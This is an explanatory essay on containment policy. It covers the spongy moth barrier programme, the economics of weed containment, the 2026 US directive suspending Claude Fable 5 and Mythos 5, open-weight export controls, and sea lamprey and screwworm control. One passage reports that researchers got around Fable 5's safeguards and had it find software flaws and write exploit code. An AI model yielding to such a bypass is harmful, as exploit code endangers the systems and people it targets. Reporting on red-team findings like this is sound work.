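Each year managers draw a line where traps catch an average of ten male moths each. The action area, the main working zone, starts about 10 kilometres beyond that line and is 100 kilometres wide. Traps are 2 kilometres apart in its nearer half and 3 in its farther half. Behind the action area, on land the moth already occupies, managers use sparser traps to measure how fast the front is moving. The programme sets about 68,000 traps a year, baited with a synthetic version of the female's scent. Beyond the action area, agencies try to eradicate any moths they find, according to the USDA Forest Service's *Spongy moth management programs*.

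Software compares the catches and flags about 730 possible new colonies a year. It recommends treating about 13% of them, and closer trapping or no action for many of the others. In most treatment, aircraft spread the synthetic scent so that males cannot find females. Where traps catch more than 60 moths each, or searchers find eggs or pupae, crews usually spray a bacterial insecticide that kills caterpillars. In an average year, crews treat only 0.8% of the action area.

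Over 20 years the moth advanced by an average of 2.6 kilometres a year, 87% less than the historical rate. Another page from the USDA Forest Service gives the reduction as 83%. Both figures compare the rate of spread under the programme with the earlier rate rather than with an untreated stretch of the front, so other causes may have contributed to the slowdown. For example, a fungus that kills the caterpillars appeared in Connecticut in 1989 and then spread across the moth's American range.

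Budget cuts provide better evidence that the programme works. Managers narrowed the action area by 10 to 20 kilometres between 2007 and 2009, and the moth spread faster in the parts they left out. In 2012 they spaced all the action area's traps 3 kilometres apart, which was too sparse to detect new colonies. Since 2014 they have used this spacing only in the farther half, which saves about $1.2 million a year with no measurable loss.

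### Why outlying colonies matter most

The moth does not travel far by itself, because females cannot fly and young caterpillars drift only short distances on silk threads. But a female may lay several hundred eggs on a vehicle or garden furniture, which someone then takes well beyond the front. The eggs start a new colony, which grows until it merges with neighbouring colonies and the main population, and the front moves forward.

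Small colonies add a lot of territory for their size. Suppose the main infestation is a circle with a radius of 100 kilometres, and 100 separate colonies each have a radius of 1 kilometre. Together, the colonies cover 1% as much land as the main infestation. If every edge advances by 1 kilometre in a year, the main infestation gains about 630 square kilometres and the colonies gain about 940 in total.

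Alexei Sharov and Andrew Liebhold modelled this process in *Model of slowing the spread of gypsy moth* (1998), which uses the insect's former name. They estimated how often colonies start at each distance from the front and how quickly they grow with age. They then simulated a barrier zone by removing every colony beyond a certain distance. The model predicted that the programme would reduce the rate of spread by 54%, and the rate fell by 59% in the early projects.

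Small colonies are also easier to eliminate, because crews don't have to kill every moth. When moths are scarce, many females never mate, and below a certain density the colony dies out without further treatment. Biologists call this an Allee effect. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* (Lampert, 2024) cites field evidence that the threshold is about two to four egg masses per hectare.

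Removing outlying colonies is not advisable for every species. EPPO's *Designing invasive alien plants’ containment strategies* (2014), a summary of research on invasive plants, recommends combining a barrier zone with eradicating outliers only where there is evidence that eradication is likely to succeed.

### What a delay is worth

Slow the Spread mostly postpones the moth's damage. Suppose a hazard will cause a loss of *D* every year for ever once it arrives. At a discount rate of *r*, the present value of those losses is *D*/*r*. If the hazard arrives *T* years later, their present value falls to (*D*/*r*)e^(−*rT*). The delay therefore saves

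(*D*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*rT*)).

The table shows the saving when the yearly loss is $100 million.

| Delay | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $50m | $49m | $49m |
| 5 years | $476m | $442m | $393m |
| 20 years | $1,648m | $1,264m | $865m |
| For ever | $5,000m | $2,000m | $1,000m |

A short delay avoids almost all the loss for the period of the delay, and the discount rate hardly affects the result. People who disagree about how much the distant future matters can therefore agree on the value of a six-month delay. The rate matters much more for long delays, as it did for needle grass in New Zealand.

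The formula leaves out what the delay costs and assumes that the yearly loss is the same whenever the hazard arrives. If people use the extra time to find better defences, the delay is worth more than the formula indicates.

The value of slowing the moth depends on how far a forest is from the front. At 19.6 kilometres a year, the moth would reach a forest 100 kilometres away in about 5 years. Slowed to 2.6 kilometres a year, it would take about 38. At a 5% discount rate, that delay is worth nearly 13 times the forest's yearly loss. For a forest 10 kilometres away, the delay is worth about 3 times the yearly loss, because even the slowed moth arrives within four years. At 1,000 kilometres, it is worth less than twice the yearly loss, because the moth would have taken half a century to arrive even without being slowed.

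### Estimates of the benefit

Estimates of the programme's return vary widely. William Leuschner and colleagues assessed a 60% reduction in the rate of spread during the 1990s and estimated a return of $2.78 per dollar if the moth does damage only once, when it arrives, and $21.60 if it does damage every year. In infested regions, outbreaks come every five to ten years and last one to three years, so the true return probably lies between these figures. A 2008 assessment by Erin Sills put the return at about 3 to 1. Wisconsin's agriculture department (DATCP) puts it at more than 4 to 1 and attributes the benefit to delay.

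Some local estimates are much higher and deserve less trust. The State of Indiana (2024) calculated that treating one site of about 2,500 hectares, at a cost of $78,376 including administration, would return $53 for each dollar spent. The state counted the value of slowing the moth by 7.3 miles a year along 150 miles of front, as if this one treatment were responsible for all of it. The State of Indiana's *Economic Analysis* (2025) gives a ratio of 8.5 to 1 for the following year's project, and its *Economic Analysis* (2026) gives 260 to 1. If the state credits each project with slowing the whole front, the ratio will be highest in years when there is least to treat.

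### Whether to reverse, stop, slow or ignore a front

In a second 1998 paper, Sharov and Liebhold treated the speed of the front as something managers choose. A negative speed means the invader retreats.

Slowing a 1-kilometre stretch of the front by 1 kilometre a year keeps one more square kilometre free of the invader each year. If the invader would do damage worth *C* a year there for ever, keeping that square kilometre free is worth *C*/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. Managers should therefore keep slowing the front until the next reduction of 1 kilometre a year in its speed would cost more than *C*/*r* annually per kilometre of front. With damage of $800 a year per square kilometre and a discount rate of 5%, the limit is $16,000 a year for each kilometre of front.

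This rule gives the best speed for a front that managers must work on indefinitely. Eradication needs a separate calculation because it ends both the damage and the spending. Sharov and Liebhold compared the two results and found that the best choice shifts from eradication to slowing, and then to doing nothing, as the occupied area grows, the damage per square kilometre falls, or the discount rate rises.

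| Choice | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Reverse the front until the species is gone | Small occupied area, high damage, low discount rate |
| Stop the front | A natural barrier to spread |
| Slow the front | Too much occupied land to eradicate the species, but a lot of valuable land still to protect |
| Ignore the front | Low damage, high discount rate, or little suitable land left to invade |

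Holding an invading species at its current front seldom makes sense without a natural barrier. If the damage justifies paying to hold the line forever, it often also justifies pushing the species back, which may eventually end the expense. The United States and Panama could afford to hold back the screwworm fly for decades because they did so at a narrow strip of land, where the line was short.

Slowing the spongy moth's spread makes sense because the moth occupies too much of the country to eradicate, but only about a third of the area where it could live.

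### What the 2024 study adds

Sharov and Liebhold took the cost of achieving each speed as given, while Lampert calculates it from the species' biology. His algorithm starts with a guess at how the population thins out across the front and calculates the treatment needed to hold the front to a chosen speed. It then makes small changes to that pattern, keeps those that make treatment cheaper, and repeats until no small change lowers the cost.

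Placing treatment well saves a lot of money. In one simulation, holding the moth almost still, at 220 metres a year, costs about $56,000 a year per kilometre of front with the best treatment and $278,000 with a treatment that preserves the front's natural profile.

The best place to treat depends on how hard the species is to find when it is rare. Some large plants are so visible that removing each one costs about the same however few are left. For these, managers should work only at the outer edge and keep it completely clear. If each removal costs more as the species gets scarcer, managers should also treat some of the established population behind the edge, so that fewer individuals disperse. In the extreme case, where treatment removes a fixed share of the population per dollar, no budget can stop the front completely. For the spongy moth, the best strategy in the model is to use the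 synthetic scent across a wide band that includes some established moths.

Lampert finds that the best speed for the front depends heavily on the strength of the Allee effect, assuming that each square kilometre kept free of the moth is worth $16,000, a value he derives from Leuschner's work. If the effect is strong, managers should push the front back by 2.4 kilometres a year. If it is weaker, they should let the front advance by 4.8 or 9.6 kilometres a year, compared with about 12 if they did nothing. The programme's measured rate of 2.6 kilometres a year falls within this range, so it is not clearly too fast or too slow.

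The model leaves out random long-distance jumps, which cause much of the moth's spread. It also probably overstates the cost of containment. Slow the Spread spends roughly $4,500 a year per kilometre of front, less than a tenth of the cost in the simulation. Part of the difference is that the real front still advances faster than 220 metres a year, but the programme also saves money by using traps to find the few places that need treatment.

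Managers may be able to save more by using the landscape. Farmland breaks up the woods along the border between Illinois and Indiana, and the moth rarely establishes there. In *Optimal strategies for utilizing host plant distributions to slow the spread*, Lampert and Liebhold study how to use such gaps in the moth's host trees.

### Is containment an easy fallback?

Governments often plan to contain a species if they cannot eradicate it. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* (Grice, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) reports that people commonly see containment as the valid fallback, even though the term has no agreed definition. In 2000 Australia published national plans for its 20 worst weeds, and 18 of the plans mentioned containment. The other two added it in 2012.

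Fletcher, Westcott and colleagues, in *Managing breaches of containment and eradication of invasive plant populations*, argue that the traits that prevent eradication of a weed often prevent containment too. To eradicate a weed, crews must clear the infested area and a surrounding buffer as wide as the distance its seeds usually travel. To contain it, they can leave the infested area alone, but they still have to find every new plant in the buffer before it sets seed. Both jobs are difficult when plants are hard to find, mature quickly or scatter seed widely. Some animals, such as invasive crayfish, pose the same problem. Crayfish hide in burrows and traps miss many of them, so both eradication and containment tend to become costly suppression with no end date, according to *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*.

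Fletcher and colleagues compare the costs for a circular infestation of radius *R*. Seeds travel a distance *d* and survive in the soil for *s* years. Eradication means searching the whole circle of radius *R* + *d* every year for *s* years. Containment means searching only the outer ring, but for ever. If searching costs the same per hectare in both cases, the two strategies cost the same when

*R* = *d* / [(1 + *r*)^(*s*/2) − 1].

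Containment is cheaper only for infestations larger than this.

| Distance seeds travel | Seed survival | Discount rate | Radius above which containment is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5 years | 5% | 770 m |
| 100 m | 20 years | 5% | 160 m |
| 100 m | 5 years | 10% | 370 m |
| 1 km | 5 years | 5% | 7.7 km |

The last row shows how a government can end up with no good option. An infestation with a radius of 5 kilometres covers about 7,900 hectares, and weed eradication has almost never worked above 1,000 hectares. Containing the infestation would cost even more than trying to eradicate it. The government may have to settle for slowing the weed's spread, protecting a few valuable places, or doing nothing.

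Whether to switch to containment also depends on why eradication failed. If plants set seed inside the buffer or just beyond it, the infested area grows, and containment may become cheaper if the two costs were already close. If managers underestimated how far seeds travel, they need a wider buffer, which raises the cost of containment by a larger proportion than the cost of eradication, so switching would be a mistake. A seed that lands very far away starts a separate infestation that crews must eradicate under either strategy, so it gives no reason to switch.

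Rare long-distance jumps are a particular problem for containment because containment never ends. If the chance of such a jump is 2% each year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over a five-year eradication campaign and 64% over fifty years of containment.

Containment can still help when a disease spreads in long jumps. *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that insects carry between plants, has spread through Apulia in southern Italy. In *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, researchers could reproduce this spread only by including long jumps in their model. The jumps were hard to predict and let the disease escape from buffer zones, but simulated containment still usually limited the infected area, often very effectively. Restricting the movement of infected plants could also make jumps less frequent.

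Slow the Spread is compatible with Fletcher and colleagues' argument because it has an easier goal. They define containment as preventing a species from reproducing outside a boundary, whereas the programme aims only to slow the spongy moth, which still gains ground most years. The programme also depends on eliminating small colonies, which is unusually easy with this moth because the synthetic scent attracts males even when they are scarce, and colonies that become small enough die out. Agencies have eradicated the moth from parts of 26 states since 1967. They would have little hope of slowing a species' spread in this way if they could not eliminate even a small colony.

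## The 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: containing AI at points of control

An AI model file can reach any country within minutes, so governments can't concentrate controls along a front the way Slow the Spread concentrates its traps. They can still act at the points where people depend on someone else to build, supply or run a model. The United States did this in June 2026 with two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and both were offline worldwide the same night.

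### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Official US policy at the time relied on voluntary cooperation. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to an advanced model before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

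The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

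Lutnick did not explain the decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, though the company had an obvious interest in that result. Officials also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

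On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the directive. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users were still inconvenienced after access returned.

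OpenAI also limited a release, though without a binding order. Two White House offices asked it to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this a lasting practice because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. After more government testing, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

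### Why the directive could not reach downloaded weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because every request went through servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If it had published the weights on 9 June, it could not have switched the model off three days later. The directive also had no force over foreign developers. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and, according to Lawfare, marketed it with the promise that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware.

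The order also fits awkwardly with export law. Export rules treat some releases of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exports to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code, and that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on these grounds.

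The legal argument would have been stronger for weights, since handing over the file probably counts as releasing the technology. However, the rules exempt software already widely available. A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, would have controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. The government's best opportunity, both legally and practically, is therefore after a developer finishes a model and before it publishes the weights.

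### Where governments can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The five main candidates differ in whom they stop.

**Chips and data centres.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. US restrictions on selling them to China have limited how much computing Chinese companies have. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees but notes that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive open-weight model, partly by using memory more efficiently. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese companies also get around the limits by renting chips through the cloud, and they buy many advanced chips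 legally. The United States has loosened the controls by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and do not appear to weaken China's drive to make its own chips.

Policing rented chips takes more work than checking shipments because officials have to track how customers use computing power over time. Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but the resulting shortages may also encourage developers to release their existing models openly. Scientific American reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing power to serve them. Moonshot published the model's weights, which let other companies serve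 the demand.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can refuse to carry a model, which stops casual users but not determined ones, as happened with LLaMA and the deleted image models. Refusals mainly hurt researchers and small firms, who rely on the big sites to find models and check that files are authentic.

Many businesses pay a cloud company to run open-weight models for them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) estimates that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Most people therefore depend on a cloud company, which can monitor and restrict them much as Anthropic does its own users. These controls would stop many unskilled users and make large-scale misuse easier to trace.

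A skilled group can avoid them by renting bare chips and loading the weights itself. In its most compressed form, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which would fit on three 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. A cloud company could not reasonably suspect every customer who rents three chips. It could inspect their machines, but hospitals and banks often choose open weights so that nobody else sees their data. Hosts in other countries may also decline to apply American rules.

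**Developers before release.** While a developer holds the only copies of a model, a government can stop its release with one decision, without searching for files or users. This is the only point at which a government can keep a particular set of weights from everyone. Blocking a release doesn't affect developers in other countries, though, and the power to do it gives officials great control over companies and what they publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a government power to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary decisions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the June letter "standardless" and doubts that Amodei had anything like it in mind.

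Governments can make it illegal or risky for businesses to use a model. In the summer of 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such measures could reduce the developer's income and stop American firms from building on its products. They would do little to prevent hacking, because criminals do not worry about compliance. Almost all of the burden would fall on users who were not the danger, though the measures may still make sense for other purposes, such as reducing American reliance on Chinese technology.

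### The case for lasting nonproliferation

The most ambitious version of containment aims to keep dangerous capabilities scarce permanently. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They point out that rival powers in the Cold War distrusted one another but still worked to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, because terrorists with such weapons would have endangered them all. The paper argues that the United States and China have a similar shared interest in keeping the most dangerous AI from what it calls rogue actors.

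Their proposal has three parts. The first is compute security, under which governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like the uranium used in nuclear weapons. They would track each chip's location, license sales, inspect data centres, and require features that let a chip confirm its location or stop working if smuggled. The second is information security, which means protecting model weights from spies, thieves, and careless or disloyal employees. The third is AI security, which covers the safeguards on hosted models, including checks on who is asking for help with subjects such as dangerous viruses.

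The proposal relies on dangerous weights never becoming public and does not require anyone to hunt down copies. Publishing a model that could help terrorists kill large numbers of people would therefore defeat it. The chips are its most promising element because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. But unlike uranium, they have a vast number of legitimate users, and running a published model takes far fewer chips than training one.

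The emphasis on cooperation between states is well founded. Suppose ten developers could publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is about 60% after one year (0.95¹⁰) and 8% after five. If the United States persuaded five of them never to publish, the five-year chance that none does would rise to only 28%. For it to reach 90%, each of the ten developers' chance of publishing would have to fall to about 0.2% a year. Persuading one country's companies is not enough for that, but an agreement between the two countries with most of the leading developers might lower the risk from nearly all of them at once.

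### What a ban buys

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks even a well-enforced ban gains little. He argues in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities, not from any one model. He assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind the leader, and open-source ones less than a year. Developers can also catch up without an equally good model. A company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable hacking results with a smaller, cheaper model. It did this by writing a better harness (the ordinary software that steers a model and gives it tools), and no export rule on weights or chips would have prevented that.

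Schneier allows that a delay could be useful if people spent it agreeing on what to do, but he sees no institution able to organize that. This standard is too strict, because a software company can use a few extra months to fix its own flaws without waiting for a world agreement. As with the spongy moth, the benefit of a short delay can nearly equal the harm that would have occurred during it. His argument is stronger against using a ban in place of other defences, and against the June directive in particular. Withdrawing one model delays access only until another good enough model is available, and OpenAI and others were still offering similar capabilities. Helen Toner, a US policy researcher, objects to lasting nonproliferation on the related ground that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling.

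American free-speech law may also limit what the government can do before release. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because people cannot read them as they read code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. This would probably mean published criteria, quick decisions and a right to go to court, none of which the June directive provided. Meeting those standards would slow the government down, but it might also make it less likely to withdraw a model over a minor fault.

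Foreign customers learned in June that the US government could cut off a tool they relied on, and do so within hours. According to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released an open model two days afterwards, which it had adapted from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The directive came too late to have caused that project, but it gave other governments and companies a good reason to prefer weights they could keep. If the US government often restricts hosted models, it could therefore push users towards models that no one can withdraw.

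Relying on Chinese weights is also risky, because Beijing could end future releases. Existing copies would still run, but they would gradually fall behind newer models, and nobody would fix their faults. A customer who loses a hosted model, by contrast, has to find a replacement the same day.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. The version published by Microsoft (2026) argues that the United States should be judged by how widely AI spreads through its economy rather than by one frontier model. Many of the signatories profit from cheap models, but they may still be right about the benefits. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should not be exempt from the duty to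 reduce risks. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from.

### Policy in December 2026

In August, the White House finished its framework for reviewing new models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit them for testing, while American open-weight models are exempt. The testing is voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky.

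The case for the exemption is that the best American open-weight models may be less capable than the closed ones, and that the administration wants them to compete with China's. But the exemption leaves out models that nobody could switch off after release, while the government reviews closed models that their developers could. If officials have time to test only some models, they should give extra weight to those whose release is irreversible. At the least, the exemption should end for any open-weight model that reaches the level at which a closed one would need testing.

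The administration had still not released the framework by mid-October, so the public could not check its details. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists basic uncertainties about which models the framework covers and who has access to it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large AI companies have seen it, while open-source developers were mostly left out. A coalition from the left and right wants it published.

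Proposals in Congress have focused more on access to American technology than on published weights. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the use of controlled chips through the cloud. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes another proposal, which would give the department clear authority over exports of certain AI systems. The department acted on its own on 16 November, issuing an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to CNAS, a US think tank. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

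China's government supports open models but also insists on control. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called both for openness and sharing and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster reads this as a tension that Beijing has not yet resolved. He points out that Beijing could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing their strongest models, so it presumably did not consider the risks unacceptable. Hacking that threatened Chinese interests might change that judgment, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach many people.

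There are signs that China's long support for open weights may be weakening. Nine days before Xi spoke, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing overseas access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Moonshot still uploaded Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, the Jamestown Foundation reports. In October Beijing announced draft export controls that CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets as a possible move away from that support.

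## Sea lamprey and screwworm: control programmes with no end date

Governments have controlled some invasive species for more than sixty years with no prospect of stopping, whereas the US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 were brief. Canada and the United States have suppressed the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, in the Great Lakes since the 1950s. Over the same period, the United States and its southern neighbours eradicated the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living animals, from North America and then maintained a barrier against its return. Pandemic travel rules interrupted lamprey control in 2020, and the screwworm got past the barrier in 2023. Both events provide evidence of what the continuous work had been preventing.

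### Poison in the streams

Sea lampreys are native to the Atlantic and spread through the upper Great Lakes about a century ago via a canal that bypasses Niagara Falls. A lamprey clamps its mouth onto a fish, rasps a hole in the skin and feeds on the blood. Caroffino and Siefkes (2026), in *Stifling a sea lamprey comeback*, write that one lamprey can kill up to 18 kilograms of fish and that lake trout catches fell by 98%. The Great Lakes Fishery Commission, the treaty body that runs the control programme, reports in *Noxious Sea Lampreys Took Advantage of COVID-19 Pandemic, New Study Finds* (2025) that nearly 2.5 million lampreys killed about 45 million kilograms of fish a year at their peak.

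The lamprey's life cycle makes control possible. Larvae spend three to six years buried in stream beds before they swim down to a lake to feed, so one treatment of a stream can kill several years' worth of lampreys. Researchers tested nearly 6,000 compounds to find one that kills lampreys while sparing most other species, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Sea lamprey once devastated the Great Lakes, where are they now?* Crews also maintain barriers that stop adults from reaching their spawning grounds.

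Most streams need no treatment. Lake Superior has 1,566 tributaries, but people have found lamprey larvae in only 175, and crews treat 62 of those every three to five years. *Sea Lamprey Control in the Great Lakes* (Barber and Van Kempen, 2025) reports that crews treated 93 tributaries across the five lakes in 2025 and operated 73 barriers.

A treatment kills about 93% of the larvae in a stream, and the survivors are enough to repopulate it. Beaver dams, springs and backwaters can also dilute the chemical or keep it out, and in 2025 low water made treatment ineffective on one branch of the Nemadji River. Lampreys also turn up in new streams. On Lake Superior alone, crews treated two streams for the first time that year.

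According to the Great Lakes Fishery Commission's *Sea Lamprey* page, the programme has cut lamprey numbers by about 90% and reduced the amount of fish they kill each year from more than 45 million kilograms to less than 4.5 million. In 2024 fishery managers declared Lake Superior's lake trout fully restored.

Controlling sea lamprey costs $15–20 million a year, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The cost may now be higher, since Canada's share alone, including research, was C$13.1 million in 2024–25. In its budget request to Canada, the Great Lakes Fishery Commission estimated that control protects at least 12.4 million kilograms of fish a year, worth C$372 million. This estimate is more useful than the $5.1 billion a year that the commission often cites, which is the output of the lakes' whole fishery, not just the part that control saves. The commission was asking for money, which may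 have inflated the estimate, but the benefit would exceed the cost even if the figure were several times too high.

### What happened when treatment stopped

Crews planned to treat 93 tributaries in 2020 but treated 26, because the border was closed and large treatments require both American and Canadian crews (James 2022). They treated 71 in 2021.

The table uses the Great Lakes Fishery Commission's index of adult lampreys, which the commission estimates from trapping in selected streams. Poisoning a stream affects the number of adults about two years later, so the 2021 index mostly reflects treatment before the pandemic and the 2023 index reflects the interruption. The figures come from the commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), *Annual Report 2021* (2021) and *Annual Report 2023* (2023), and from Barber and Van Kempen.

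| Lake | Tributaries treated, 2020 | Tributaries treated, 2021 | Adult index, 2021 | Adult index, 2023 | Adult index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 10 | 16 | 27,174 | 62,265 | 40,610 |
| Michigan | 11 | 20 | 15,507 | 24,282 | 21,273 |
| Huron | 5 | 22 | 39,128 | 33,640 | 44,591 |
| Erie | 0 | 2 | 449 | 3,455 | 803 |
| Ontario | 0 | 11 | 5,187 | 56,000 | 11,584 |

Lake Ontario went a full year without treatment, and its sea lamprey index later rose almost elevenfold. In 2021 the index had barely changed from 4,971 the year before, so an observer could have concluded that the treatment was unnecessary. By the time the damage appeared, the larvae that crews had missed were already feeding in the lake.

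The interruption was not a controlled experiment, and Lake Huron's index fell. *Sea Lamprey control reduction during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Marcy-Quay, Lewandoski and colleagues, 2025) found more adult lampreys across the lakes as a whole but only a weak association with wounds on lake trout. The evidence of harm is stronger in Lake Ontario, where wounding of Chinook and coho salmon rose more than tenfold.

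An earlier cutback had a similar result. In the 1990s, the commission wanted to use less poison because of its cost and public concern about pesticides, and it expected research to produce alternatives. *Advances in the use of lampricides to control sea lampreys* reports that crews were using 36% less of the main poison by 1999. The alternatives did not make up for the reduction, and lamprey numbers and wounds on lake trout rose throughout the Great Lakes.

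Caroffino and Siefkes put the economic loss from the pandemic cutback at nearly $270 million, including nearly $90 million in Lake Ontario. Based on Smithsonian's figure, two full years of control would have cost up to $40 million. Even if the cutback had saved all of that, the losses would have been almost seven times the savings.

The setback was temporary. Traps caught 37,800 adult lampreys in 2025, close to the 2017–2019 average of 38,167, according to Outdoor News' *Report shows invasive sea lamprey abundance returning to pre-pandemic levels*. But the US government cut the programme's funding in 2025 before reversing many of the cuts, according to the Great Lakes Commission's *Trump cuts threaten Great Lakes Sea Lamprey Control Program* (2025). Lampreys could also evolve resistance to the poison, and no other method is ready to replace it.

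### Why sterile flies work, and when they fail

The screwworm fly lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, mostly livestock and wildlife but sometimes people. The American entomologist Edward Knipling saw that because a female usually mates only once, she leaves no offspring if her mate is sterile. Factories therefore rear enormous numbers of flies and sterilize them with radiation, and aircraft release them over infested land.

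Suppose a wild population would multiply *R* times each generation without control. If it has *W* males and a programme adds *S* sterile ones that compete equally for mates, only *W*/(*W* + *S*) of the females mate with a fertile male. The next generation has

*RW*²/(*W* + *S*) males,

so the population shrinks only if *W* is less than *S*/(*R* − 1). With invented figures of fivefold growth and 9 million sterile males released each generation, the limit is 2.25 million wild males.

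| Generation | Starting with 1 million wild males | Starting with 3 million wild males |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 3.8 million |
| 2 | 132,000 | 5.5 million |
| 3 | 9,500 | 10.5 million |
| 4 | 50 | 28.2 million |

Poisoning and hunting get harder as a species becomes rare, but releasing sterile flies gets more effective, because the same number of sterile males competes with fewer wild ones. That is why the method could finish an eradication. For the same reason, a programme with a fixed supply of flies can lose control of an outbreak that grows too large for that supply. Sterile males also compete less well than wild ones, so programmes need more of them than they would if the two competed equally.

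The United States was considered free of the screwworm in 1966 (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). Reinfestations from Mexico continued for years, so the United States and its partners pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and by 2006 they had cleared it from Panama. They released sterile flies over eastern Panama, where the land is narrow, with no planned end date, rather than try to eradicate the screwworm from South America. A factory in Panama supplied the flies, and inspectors checked livestock for infested wounds.

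### How the barrier failed

Panama's recorded cases rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023. The fly reached Costa Rica the same year and southern Mexico in November 2024. By early June 2026 it was in Texas. CIDRAP's *Texas reports New World screwworm in 3-week-old calf* describes one of the cases there.

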